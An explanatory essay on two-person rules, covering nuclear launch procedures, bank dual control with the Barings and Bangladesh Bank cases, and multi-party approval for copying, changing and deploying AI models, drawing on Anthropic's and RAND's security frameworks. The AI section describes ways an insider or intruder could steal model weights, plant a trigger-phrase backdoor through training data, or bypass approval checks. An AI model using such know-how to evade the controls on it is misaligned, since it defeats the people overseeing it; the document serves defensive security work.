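# Two-person rules as checks on individual insiders and on the leadership of organizations

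## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

A two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to take part in an act, so that neither can do it alone. Organizations use such rules for dangerous or valuable acts, such as launching a missile, paying out a bank's money or copying an AI model, mainly to stop one person who has authorized access from misusing it. The United States Air Force applies a two-person rule, which it calls the "two-person concept", to the nuclear weapons in its custody. The U.S. Air Force instruction *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) said the rule was meant to "make sure that a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act" or an unauthorized procedure on a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component (a part whose corruption could make the weapon less safe). This text later became Chapter 5 of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear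 Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which has the more modest aim to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do such things. The later wording is probably more accurate, because a second person in the room makes a wrong act much harder to carry out unseen but not impossible.

### No-lone zones and valid teams

A no-lone zone is an area where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Units post signs for these zones at entry points inside the building, but not outside it.

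The Air Force requires both people to have passed a reliability screening, completed the training, and been designated for the particular task. They must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure. A guard who doesn't understand the wiring therefore can't serve as the second person while a technician rewires a component. The Air Force treats such a person as a visitor, who may enter only with an escort of two qualified people.

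Screening continues after a person has the job. The Mobility Forum's *Safe, Secure, and Reliable* quotes the Air Force manual on the purpose of this continuous evaluation, which is to protect the deterrent from insiders, meaning people with authorized access who could misuse it. Even screened people cannot always be paired. Two members with only interim certification cannot form a team, and the person who controls entry to a zone cannot pair up with someone inside it. The amended instruction requires the commander to authorize both members of a team and a supervisor to verify that they qualify (U.S. Air Force, 2020). The same chain of command therefore approves both members, which does little harm as long as the threat comes from subordinates.

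Personnel must report a violation whenever someone was alone in such a zone and could have tampered with or damaged a weapon, even if nothing happened. Lapses that create no such opportunity are allowed. For example, teammates may briefly lose sight of each other, and a third person may use a lavatory inside the zone unobserved if it gives no access to anything critical and the other two know where he is. Under the 2020 instruction, service members who disregard the requirements violate Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers disobedience of orders and regulations.

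The 2013 instruction allowed deviation from the rule only where the safety rules for a weapon system specifically authorized it or where an emergency immediately threatened people's safety or the weapon's security. War-plan exercises do not count as emergencies. The 2020 text adds an exception for maintenance. Once a team has removed all critical components from a launch control center, one qualified person may watch the door alone if two combination locks secure the entrance and nobody knows both combinations.

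Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), the one prohibition that holds even in an emergency is that nobody may use a nuclear weapon without a valid, properly authenticated order. The rules also apply in wartime, and the Air Force cannot relax them by itself because it implements them at the direction of the secretary of defense.

### From order to launch

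The Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile, stands in squadrons of 50. Five launch control centers serve each squadron, with two officers on duty in each. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, traces what happens once the president, who alone can order nuclear use, has done so. A command center, probably the one at the Pentagon, converts the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and codes that unlock the missiles. The crews receive it within seconds, and each crew then goes through the same steps:

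1. The officers open a safe that holds sealed authenticators, cards with codes that match those in a genuine order. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one of them.
2. They compare the codes on the card with the codes in the message. Both officers must authenticate the order before the crew begins to enable or launch a missile.
3. They enter the number of the strike plan into the launch computer, which moves the missiles' aim from open ocean, their peacetime setting, to the targets in the plan. They unlock the missiles with the codes from the message.
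4. At the appointed time they turn their launch keys together. The key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.

The older Titan II missile had the same physical safeguard, with its launch switches placed so that no one person could reach them all (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*).

When the two officers in a launch crew turn their keys, they cast one vote, and two votes from the squadron's five crews launch the missiles. A launch therefore takes four officers in two separate centers. A single vote only starts a timer, which the U.S. Air Force sets to at least 30 minutes so that crews in other centers have time to notice the command and inhibit it. The Air Force requires any crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command to begin inhibiting it at once. At least two centers must normally be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. If one center could launch a missile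 and no other could stop it, personnel must lock that missile in a safe position.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a launch requires two votes out of five. Let *q* be the chance that both officers in a given crew would launch without authority, and assume that each crew acts independently. If any one crew could launch, the squadron's risk would be about 5*q*. If two must vote, the risk is about 10*q*², since five crews make ten possible pairs. If *q* is one in a thousand, requiring the second vote reduces the risk from one in 200 to one in 100,000.

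The opposite risk is that crews balk at a genuine order. If each of the five crews independently carries it out with probability *p*, the chance of at least two votes is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴, which is 81 percent at *p* = 0.5. If a launch required all five votes, the chance would be only 3 percent.

Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. Refusals would do more if they fell in different crews, since one refuser in each of four crews would leave only a single vote. But the one-vote timer implies that even this vote would eventually take effect unless another crew inhibited it. An officer who wanted to stop a genuine order would then have to act against it, not just refuse to take part.

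The U.S. Air Force takes equal care when no launch order has been given. No individual, courier team, or installation team may have access to the full set of codes needed to enable or launch a weapon, so even two teammates who collude still lack some of the codes they need. Two-person teams put seals on the launch panels and inspect them at every crew change. Before certain launch tests, two people who had no part in configuring the site must recheck it. The Air Force also studies the risk of unauthorized launch, looking for weaknesses that "an agent or agents" could exploit, with or without authorized access.

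The rule also treats local commanders as possible insiders. One member of a missile crew may sleep on duty, but both must be awake when anyone else is in the center. A wing or squadron commander can visit without waking the sleeper only if he holds a reliability certification, does not know the current unlock codes, has had no access to the studies of unauthorized launch, and is the squadron's only visitor. The rule can restrict these commanders, who are the crew's own superiors, because people above them wrote it.

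Underground crews have not always followed the rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the door open to more scrutiny* relays an Associated Press report of two incidents in 2013, at Minot in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana, in which crews deliberately left the blast door open while one officer slept. The rules require both officers to be awake when the door is open. In each case the Air Force punished the crew commander and the deputy. The arrangement evidently suited both of them, and two people who share a long shift in a sealed room have good reason to be lenient with each other.

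### Submarines, coded locks and readiness

A ballistic missile submarine has no neighboring crews to outvote or inhibit it, so the Navy divides the check between several people on board and higher authority. The captain and the executive officer must agree that the order is valid. They then open a safe to get the "fire-control" key, using a combination that nobody on board knows until it arrives in the launch order. Knight-Boyle reports that a launch takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives, compared with as little as two minutes for a Minuteman.

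The safe prevents a crew from launching on its own decision. More keys on board could not do this, because a unanimous crew would still have everything it needed to launch.

Permissive action links, coded locks in or on a weapon that prevent anyone from arming it without the right code, serve the same purpose on other weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, where American officials feared that an unstable ally or an advancing enemy might gain control of them. Some missiles on allied soil also needed a second key, held by the host country. In some early versions of the locks, two people each knew part of the combination. Later versions take a 12-digit code and disable the weapon after repeated wrong entries. General Horace Wade, who served under Thomas Power at Strategic Air Command, the Cold War bomber and missile force, recalled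 worrying that before the locks arrived, Power could have launched the force himself under some conditions.

Every such lock can also stop an authorized launch, for example if a code is lost, a crew member dies or an officer is cautious. Commanders want weapons that never go off without authority and always go off when ordered, but whatever strengthens the first guarantee tends to weaken the second. The U.S. Air Force includes this trade-off in the stated purpose of its program, which seeks maximum surety (its word for safety, security and control together) "consistent with operational requirements". The vote threshold and the code sent with the order are both compromises between these two goals.

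Accounts differ on whether commanders always honored the settlement. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading analyst of nuclear safety, said that Strategic Air Command feared the codes would be missing in a crisis, so it set them to eight zeros in every launch control center and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, commanders had quietly disabled a control on themselves while keeping the two-person rule for their crews.

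### Cryptographic material and the Walker ring

The military has a related rule for secrets that someone could copy. *Two-Person Integrity*, a training text, defines it for cryptographic keying material, the settings that let a machine encrypt and decrypt messages. Two authorized people must be present whenever anyone handles the material. The containers have two combination locks, the equipment has two locking devices and a physical barrier, and no one may ever hold both combinations or both keys.

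The case of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, shows the kind of insider threat such a rule must counter. With his brother, his son and a friend, he sold Navy cipher material to the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*, the ring enabled the Soviets to decipher secure Navy communications from 1967 to 1984, an advantage like the one Britain gained by reading German naval traffic in the Second World War. In a 2001 thesis, Major Laura Heath examined one of the systems Walker compromised, the broadcast that carried operational orders to ships at sea. In the abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2009), *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, she asked why the system was so defenseless against "one rogue sailor, acting alone".

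The Navy seems to have responded to Walker's arrest by requiring two-person control of cryptographic material. Under a post by Schneier (2005), a reader who signed himself Boyd and described himself as a contemporary of Walker's wrote that the requirement followed the arrest, divided everyone into two groups and became "a scheduling nightmare". This is one veteran's memory in a blog comment, so it is weak evidence that the arrest caused the change, but the rule does closely fit what Walker did. A second signature when the material was issued would not have caught him, because he could copy it silently and leave the original in place. Having a colleague with him whenever he handled it might have. He could still have spied, since he did recruit three other people, but he would have had to recruit whichever colleague held the other combination.

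### Two hard cases: a cockpit and a submarine

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit to use the toilet. The co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. U.S. airlines already kept two crew members in the cockpit at all times, with a flight attendant coming in whenever a pilot left. Within days many aviation authorities and airlines elsewhere adopted the same practice. Some authorities later changed the requirement to a recommendation, and in 2017 German airlines, including Germanwings, dropped the practice. They argued that it did not make flying safer and added risks, since the reinforced door stayed open longer at each changeover.

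By the Air Force's standard, a pilot and a flight attendant are not a valid team. The attendant isn't trained to recognize a wrong altitude in the autopilot, and is unlikely to win a struggle for the controls. More fundamentally, a missile crew member who does nothing prevents the crew's vote, because the system requires two keys, whereas a flight attendant who does nothing doesn't stop the pilot, who can fly the aircraft alone. The attendant can, however, open the door from inside and let the captain back in, which might have been enough to prevent the crash of Flight 9525. The airlines' decision is therefore open to argument, and crashes of this kind are too rare for anyone to measure what the rule achieved.

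People most often cite the Soviet submarine B-59 as an example of a second person preventing the use of a nuclear weapon. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force it to surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, its air was foul, and it had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, later wrote that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. In the popular version, three officers had to consent to firing, two agreed, and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused.

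Much of this is uncertain. Orlov himself described no vote. He said that Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the danger came later, after the boat had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing and dazzling the men on the bridge with searchlights. Other submarine veterans have doubted that Savitsky gave the order Orlov described. Accounts also differ on whether any formal rule required two or three officers to agree, and on whether the captain could have fired at all without permission from Moscow.

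If Arkhipov did calm the captain, he had advantages that no key system supplies. He held a senior post in the brigade, and Savitsky had not chosen him and could not dismiss him. He could also see and hear what Savitsky did, and form his own view of whether war had started. The officers on B-59 had to decide whether to fire, not authenticate an order, so a second officer could reach a different answer from the first.

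### What the crews verify

American launch crews establish only that the order is authentic. Two people must agree that the codes in the message match the codes in the safe. The U.S. Air Force standard prohibits deliberately launching a weapon "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". Similarly, for safety design, Air Force designers treat targeting data as valid when it arrives through national command channels.

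The launch procedure includes no step for judging whether an order is wise. Major Harold Hering's Air Force career ended after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Lawfulness is a harder matter, because officers have a duty to refuse a manifestly illegal order, but a crew has little information for judging whether an order is illegal. The message is about 150 characters of codes and plan numbers, with no explanation of the reasons or circumstances. Knight-Boyle explains that military lawyers review strike options before the president sees them, and that even an option devised during a crisis gets an expedited review. The procedure assumes that others have settled the legal question by the time a message reaches the missile fields.

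The calculation about independent crews does not apply to a genuine but disastrous order. A second vote sharply reduces the risk from madness or bribery because two crews would have to go mad or be bribed separately. A genuine order reaches all five crews at once, the codes match in every center, and each officer who turns a key has followed the procedure correctly.

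## Dual control and separation of duties in banks

Unlike a missile launch, a theft from a bank can go unnoticed for years if the thief also keeps the records, so banks have to guard against concealment as well as theft. Under dual control, two people must act together to open, release or pay something. Under separation of duties, different people carry out successive steps of one transaction, so that no one person can both commit a wrong and conceal it. Bankers often call such controls the "four-eyes" principle. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework*, for example, requires banks to have such checks and lists segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures.

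### Vaults, keys and cash drawers

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks and examines many of them. *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of the FDIC's examiners' manual, describes dual control, or "joint custody", as making two or more people equally accountable for protecting an item. For example, two employees may hold keys to different locks on a vault, or each know half of its combination. If both guard their keys or numbers carefully, "only collusion can bypass this control feature".

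The FDIC's examples include reserve cash, collateral that a thief could sell, blank official checks and unissued bank cards. They also include spare keys and combinations, because an employee with one key and access to the spare for the other lock could open both alone.

Two locks alone do not amount to dual control. In an examination report in its manual, the FDIC faults a bank for lacking dual control over bearer bonds, which belong to whoever holds them, even though the bank kept several in a drawer with two locks.

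The FDIC recommends giving each teller sole access to one cash drawer instead of using dual control. If two people share a drawer and money goes missing, the bank can't tell which of them is responsible and may dismiss the wrong one. Random counts replace the second person as the check. This makes sense for small sums that someone can count quickly, but one dishonest person alone with the reserve cash could steal far more before the next count.

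### A wire transfer from entry to audit

Banks use for payments a form of the two-person rule called maker-checker. When a manufacturer asks its bank to wire $400,000 to a supplier, for example, one employee (the maker) enters the payment and another (the checker) releases it.

The maker types in the supplier's name and account number and the amount. The system holds the payment, and the maker cannot send it. A maker who invents a payment, or replaces the supplier's account number with a friend's, has not yet moved any money.

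The checker compares the entry with the manufacturer's instruction, then releases or rejects it. She must not be able to edit it, because she could then act as both maker and checker by changing the account number and releasing the payment. For the same reason, the system must not let whoever made the entry release it. These limits prevent either employee from stealing alone, but the two can still steal together, and a checker can also release an honest mistake, as happened in 2020 when Citibank accidentally paid Revlon's lenders.

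A thief might change a supplier's stored details weeks before a genuine payment, which would then go to the wrong account even though the entry matched the bank's file. The FDIC therefore wants two authorized people to act before anyone changes a master file, the standing record that holds such details. When an employee adds or removes a hold on an account, the system should print an exception report for someone who had no part in the change. The FDIC generally considers well-designed automated controls superior to manual ones. One likely reason is that a busy office can skip a second signature on paper more easily than a step that the software enforces.

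After the payment is made, a third employee reconciles the bank's books with the statement from the institution that carried it. If the maker and checker colluded and recorded the $400,000 as something else, the statement will show a payment that the books do not explain. Finding the discrepancy may not recover the money, but the risk of being found makes a second theft much riskier. The FDIC therefore says that people who originate transactions should not reconcile them to the general ledger, and that people who sign official checks should not reconcile the accounts those checks draw on.

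The audit log records who entered, changed and released the payment, and when. Employees can't plausibly deny their entries, and auditors can look for patterns, such as two employees who always release each other's unusual payments. The log is unreliable for both purposes if the people whose actions it records can edit it. Technicians pose a particular risk because they can often access the records directly, and the FDIC says they should not initiate and process transactions.

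The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, warns in *Operational risk* (2026) that a person or team given conflicting duties, without dual control or some other countermeasure, may be able to hide losses and errors. The warning covers teams because two colleagues who share every duty can hide a loss as easily as one person can.

### Compulsory leave

The FDIC recommends that every officer and employee spend at least two consecutive weeks a year away from their duties, on vacation, in another job or a combination of the two. The Basel Committee lists the same two-week absence among its traditional controls. The purpose is to catch embezzlers, who usually have to be present to alter records and answer questions. While they are away, a customer's complaint or an unexplained entry goes to a colleague who has no reason to hide it.

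The FDIC says that leave loses much or all of its benefit as a control unless someone else does the absent employee's job. An employee can also keep a fraud going by logging in remotely, so the agency suggests suspending or restricting system access during long absences, or at least monitoring it. It also advises banks that rotate staff between jobs not to tell them in advance.

Mandatory leave also helps against collusion, which defeats both dual control and maker-checker. When one of two employees who are stealing together goes on leave, they must either recruit the replacement or stop for two weeks and hope that no one discovers the theft.

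### Barings: one manager over both offices

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 200 years old, failed on 26 February 1995 after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, hid losses larger than the bank's capital. That July, the Board of Banking Supervision published the findings of its official inquiry in *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, summarized them in a statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

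Leeson joined Barings Futures Singapore in 1992 as both general manager and head trader. He was authorized to exploit small price differences between nearly identical contracts on the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, buying on one and selling on the other. Such matched trades carry little risk. But he also made large unmatched bets on Japanese shares and bonds, and lost money almost from the start.

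In a trading firm, the front office normally makes trades, and the back office records and settles them and checks them against the other parties' records. Leeson ran both offices. A former colleague named Dickel told the South China Morning Post that Leeson "would do trades, and confirmation of trades came to him too."

*Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the inquiry report, explains how Leeson used this position. In July 1992 his office opened account 88888, nominally an error account, which firms use to hold trades they cannot yet reconcile. He had a systems consultant remove it from the daily reports to London. He then traded between this account and the bank's legitimate ones, and told the settlement staff to change the prices in the books afterwards.

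On 26 January 1995, for instance, the secret account bought 16,276 contracts from a legitimate account at 18,210, but the books showed an average price of 18,378. Each point was worth 500 yen per contract, so the extra 168 points gave the legitimate account a false profit of about 1.37 billion yen and added the same amount to the hidden loss. Anyone in an independent back office could have found the discrepancy by comparing the books with the exchange's prices.

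Leeson's settlement staff entered the altered prices, and according to a passage of the report in The Independent, he had given them standing instructions to shred one copy of the secret account's records and hand him the other. Several people therefore handled the false trades, but they all took orders from Leeson, whose trades they were recording. Adding clerks under him would not have separated the duties, because that required a back office that answered to someone else. It is unclear whether any of the staff knowingly helped him. The inquiry could not establish whether he had acted alone, partly because legal obstacles kept documents in Singapore and partly because he declined to cooperate.

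*Not Just One Man* also gives the inquiry's comparison of what Leeson reported with what he actually lost.

| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| January–February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

Closing Nick Leeson's positions raised Barings' total loss to £927 million, compared with group capital of about £350 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The Reserve Bank added that the losses he had accumulated by the end of 1994 might not have caused the bank to collapse.

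In August 1994 the bank's own auditors described Leeson's two roles as "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing checks, and signing off the reconciliations with the exchange and with the banks. A regional manager told them that Leeson would give up these duties immediately. He kept all of them. According to *2020 hindsight* (Dubow, 2020), a post on a Bank of England staff blog, no one ever checked whether he had given them up.

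London was in effect the checker for his requests for cash, so each request was another chance to catch him. Managers there sent the money without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with known trades. They believed they were lending the money to clients, but Clarke told Parliament that the apparent loans exceeded £300 million, while the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral.

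The profits should also have raised suspicion. The Basel Committee's list of controls now includes a search for units with implausible returns, such as "a supposedly low-risk, low-margin trading activity generating unusually high returns", which fairly describes what Leeson claimed to be doing. Dubow thinks nobody pressed Leeson because questioning a star earner too closely can damage a career.

### Bangladesh Bank: two logins, one thief

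In February 2016 thieves tried to empty an account that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They had broken into Bangladesh Bank's computers and stolen credentials for SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. TBS Graduates' *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* reports that they had the logins of two officials. On 4 February, just before the Bangladeshi weekend, they sent 35 payment requests totalling $951 million.

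Most of the payments never went through. Fortune (2016) reported that $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines and passed into casinos, and that most of it was still missing that April. Bangladesh Bank later put the theft at $101 million in a lawsuit, according to Willkie's *National bank of Bangladesh sues to recover funds* (2019). The larger figure probably includes about $20 million that the bank recovered from Sri Lanka. In 2018 the US Justice Department brought charges alleging that North Korean entities were responsible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *SWIFT-related bank heists*. Some people also suspect that the thieves had help inside the bank.

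If the system required one official's login to enter a payment and another's to release it, as payment systems commonly do, the theft satisfied the rule. Such software checks credentials, so one intruder with both officials' passwords can meet the requirement alone. The second login also reduces the risk much less than the second missile crew does. If a thief has a one in a thousand chance of getting each login, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting both is one in a million. But if both officials work on the same network, a single break-in may expose both logins, and the chance remains close to one in a thousand.

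A bank can imitate the widely spaced key slots of a missile crew by giving each approver a separate physical device, or by having someone telephone a known official before a large payment is sent. Reconciliation needs similar protection. According to Fortune, researchers at BAE, a defense company, found that the thieves had used malicious software to hide their activity and delay discovery. An employee who reconciles payments on the same compromised machines may therefore see only what the thieves want him to see, so the statement should reach him by another route.

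### Whom the controls protect

Bank supervisors expect management to design these controls. According to the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual*, shareholders place the directors in a position of trust, and the directors may delegate daily business but not responsibility for unsound policies. The Basel Committee expects senior managers to turn the approved framework into specific procedures and to assign authority and reporting lines. Management therefore decides which payments need a checker and who that checker will be. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) makes management, rather than internal auditors, responsible for designing and operating the controls. The auditors provide assurance that helps the board and senior managers "protect their organisation and its reputation".

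Dual control therefore protects a bank's owners and managers against its staff. At Barings, the head office could have ended Leeson's control of the back office at any time before the collapse, but his settlement clerks could not, because he led the Singapore office.

Supervisors do provide some checks on senior managers. The FDIC strongly encourages banks to have an audit committee made up entirely of outside directors, who take no part in daily operations. Ideally, the chief internal auditor reports only to that committee on audit matters, including the auditor's own budget and pay, and auditors should be able to discuss their findings without management present. These arrangements make it harder for an executive to silence an auditor, but they mostly rely on later review and do not give an outside director the second login for each payment.

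Managers can also override controls, and executives who commit fraud often rely on this power. The Basel Committee asks banks to track reports of overrides, along with approved exceptions and other departures from policy. It does not ask them to abolish overrides, which an urgent payment or a broken system may sometimes justify.

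## Multi-party approval for changing, copying and deploying AI models

An AI company's most valuable assets are files, which a thief can copy while leaving the originals in place, as John Walker did with the Navy's cipher keys. A company can guard its files with multi-party approval, a software rule that blocks an action until a set number of designated people have approved it. But staff have to work with these files every day, so the company can't simply lock them in a vault.

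### What one insider could do

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. RAND, an American research organization, studied how companies could protect them from theft (RAND, 2024). Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but a thief could run a stolen model for about half a cent per 750 words. The thief could use computers that the developer doesn't monitor, and retrain the model to drop its safeguards. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

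Training code and data shape how a model behaves, so an insider who altered them could weaken the model's safety training or make it behave differently whenever its input contains a secret phrase. The company would then deliver the altered model to its customers.

A deployed model also processes written instructions, usually called a system prompt, along with each user's message. One person can rewrite these instructions in minutes, without retraining the model, and change the answers every user gets, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.

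Finally, an employee who could release a model without anyone else's approval might do so before the safety tests were finished. If he published the weights, nobody could recall them.

Requiring a second person's approval protects a model's weights better than its architecture, or basic design. The weights of a leading model take up a terabyte or more, so a company has a fair chance of noticing a copy. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and RAND points out that many researchers need to know it, so an approver can't withhold it from them.

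### The 2023 proposal for two-party control

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed "two-party control" in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) for all systems that developers use to build, train, host and deploy frontier models, the most advanced of their time. It compared the idea to vaults that need two keys, and said that large technology companies already used such controls widely and that even young AI companies could afford them.

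Under this design nobody has standing access to critical production systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker and gives a business reason. If the coworker agrees, the employee gets access for a limited time.

Multi-party approval improves security largely by ending permanent access. Suppose an engineer needs access to the model weights for four hours a month. If his access is permanent, a thief who steals his login can reach the weights at any time. If he has access only during those four hours, the stolen login is enough by itself for only about half a percent of the month, and at any other time the thief has to persuade a coworker to approve a new request.

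Two-party control is looser than the nuclear two-person rule, because a coworker approves an engineer's access for a period and then goes back to her own job. It is also looser than maker-checker in a bank, because she sees only the reason for access, and the engineer can do many things once he has access.

Anthropic also wanted developers to adopt two existing standards for secure software, which together would let anyone trace a deployed model back to the company that built it. Code approval depends on a similar link, because a reviewer's consent means little if the company can't show that the code she read is the code now running.

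### Reading weights, changing code and deploying

Public evidence of multi-party approval is strongest for reading model weights. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to end persistent, high-privilege access to them. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the system in operation. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic activated with its Claude Opus 4 model. The activation was a precaution, because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

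Any employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval when making the request. The permission expires automatically. According to Anthropic, this makes it less likely that an attacker who takes over one account can reach the weights, and it gives the security team less activity to monitor.

The evidence about code changes is less complete. For the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires additional reviews "on some changes", but does not specify which changes need them or how many reviewers are required. Engineers must also sign their changes cryptographically, and designated teams own the critical parts. The 2024 plan was broader, with mandatory review of all production code and a security review of infrastructure changes.

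Neither document explains who must agree before someone changes the training data or starts a training run. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, including training processes or data that conflict with the company's published principles for Claude. This monitoring might expose a saboteur after he has acted, but it does not require him to get anyone's consent first.

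Less is public about approval for deploying models than for changing or copying them. Anthropic requires the partners that host its models to have "access approval controls for model deployments", along with code review by more than one person. It describes these as equivalent to its own controls, so it presumably has similar ones. But it does not explain who approves a deployment, whether one approver is enough, or whether changing a model's written instructions counts as a deployment.

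This is mostly Anthropic's description of its own practice. Anthropic reports that outside auditors examined an early design of its controls and suggested important improvements. That provides some independent evidence about the design, but less about daily use. Anthropic also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work, so in May 2025 staff could still get around at least some of the controls. It does not say whether two-party control was one of them.

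*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023. Such a framework can commit a company to a level of security without showing how the company approves individual requests.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND gives companies a more specific standard. After interviewing 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, it defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The following table shows what each level requires for access and approval, in addition to the requirements of the levels below it.

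| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main requirements for access and approval |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant staff; a log of who reached the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Physical security keys or similar hardware; a log that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two approvers for changes to sensitive code; several approvers for a full copy of the weights |
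| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | A wait of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No one works with the system alone |

RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights. Another 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own code on them through a connection that limits how much data comes out. Nobody would have permanent access.

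RAND also calls for making it impossible for engineers to bypass the two approvers for sensitive code. Some software has a "force submit" function that lets an engineer push a change through without approval, and an engineer who can edit the files directly can avoid the approval system.

The 24-hour wait at SL4 addresses a weakness that the Bangladesh Bank theft exposed. An attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can propose a malicious change from one and approve it from the other, perhaps while both employees are asleep. The wait gives other people time to see the change and block it.

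At SL4, RAND also says that even two people together should not be able to physically reach the protected machines without further approval. People with direct access to the weights would go through screening comparable to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the American military uses for nuclear work. At SL5, the company would in effect create a no-lone zone around the system. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5.

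One of RAND's SL4 requirements is that employees have clear instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior company official is involved. These instructions help against a leader only if a subordinate knows about the access and is willing to report a superior.

RAND's security levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND recognizes that protecting models from tampering is also important, but leaves it outside the study. A company could therefore satisfy every level and still let one employee rewrite a chatbot's instructions. Anthropic's 2023 proposal was less detailed but also applied to training and deployment systems.

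### An engineer asks to copy the weights

Suppose a company is opening a new data center and an engineer has to copy a one-terabyte model there. The steps below combine Anthropic's account of its own system with RAND's requirements for SL3. The two-hour limit is invented.

1. The engineer files a request that names the model, the destination and the reason. He touches his physical security key to prove that the person at the keyboard has it.
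2. The software sends the request to the approvers. For ordinary access, Anthropic requires one other person. For a full copy, RAND wants several people to approve, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and a member of the security staff to review the request before anything happens.
3. The approvers authorize a fixed number of copies, in this case one. The copy must stay within the company's access controls.
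4. The software opens access for two hours, and the engineer makes the copy.
5. His access expires. The log shows which account made the copy and when, along with the request and the approvals. Security staff read a sample of such records, and software searches the rest for anything unusual.

Before she agrees, an approver can check that the request came from the engineer's account and that someone used his key. She can also check that the data center exists, that the company plans to put a copy of the model there, and that this engineer is responsible for making it. If anything looks odd, she can call him.

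The approver can't tell what the person requesting access will do once he has it. He might make the approved copy of the model and then start another, or malicious software on his laptop might use the session he has just opened. The approver can compare the request only with the company's own plans, whereas a bank's checker has a customer's instruction to compare it with. If a manager has written an improper copy into those plans, the request will match them.

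The time limit does little to stop the engineer himself. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data center, he could copy a terabyte in about 13 minutes. The limit mainly protects against someone who steals his login later.

To stop him from taking a second copy out during the two hours, the company has to limit what the system lets him do. RAND wants authorized users at SL3 to work through software that makes copying difficult. One version lets them run any code on a server that sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years. Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary, but expected them eventually to be low enough that a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out before anyone noticed.

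Such limits can also restrain people who collude, provided the company caps everyone's combined output. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month. A researcher acting alone would need 83 years to take out a terabyte, but 50 researchers who pooled their quotas would need only 20 months. RAND also warns that a compressed or partial copy may work well enough, and advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. The 50 researchers could take out that tenth in two months. RAND also suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Under that limit, taking out a tenth would require at least ten years, however many people took part.

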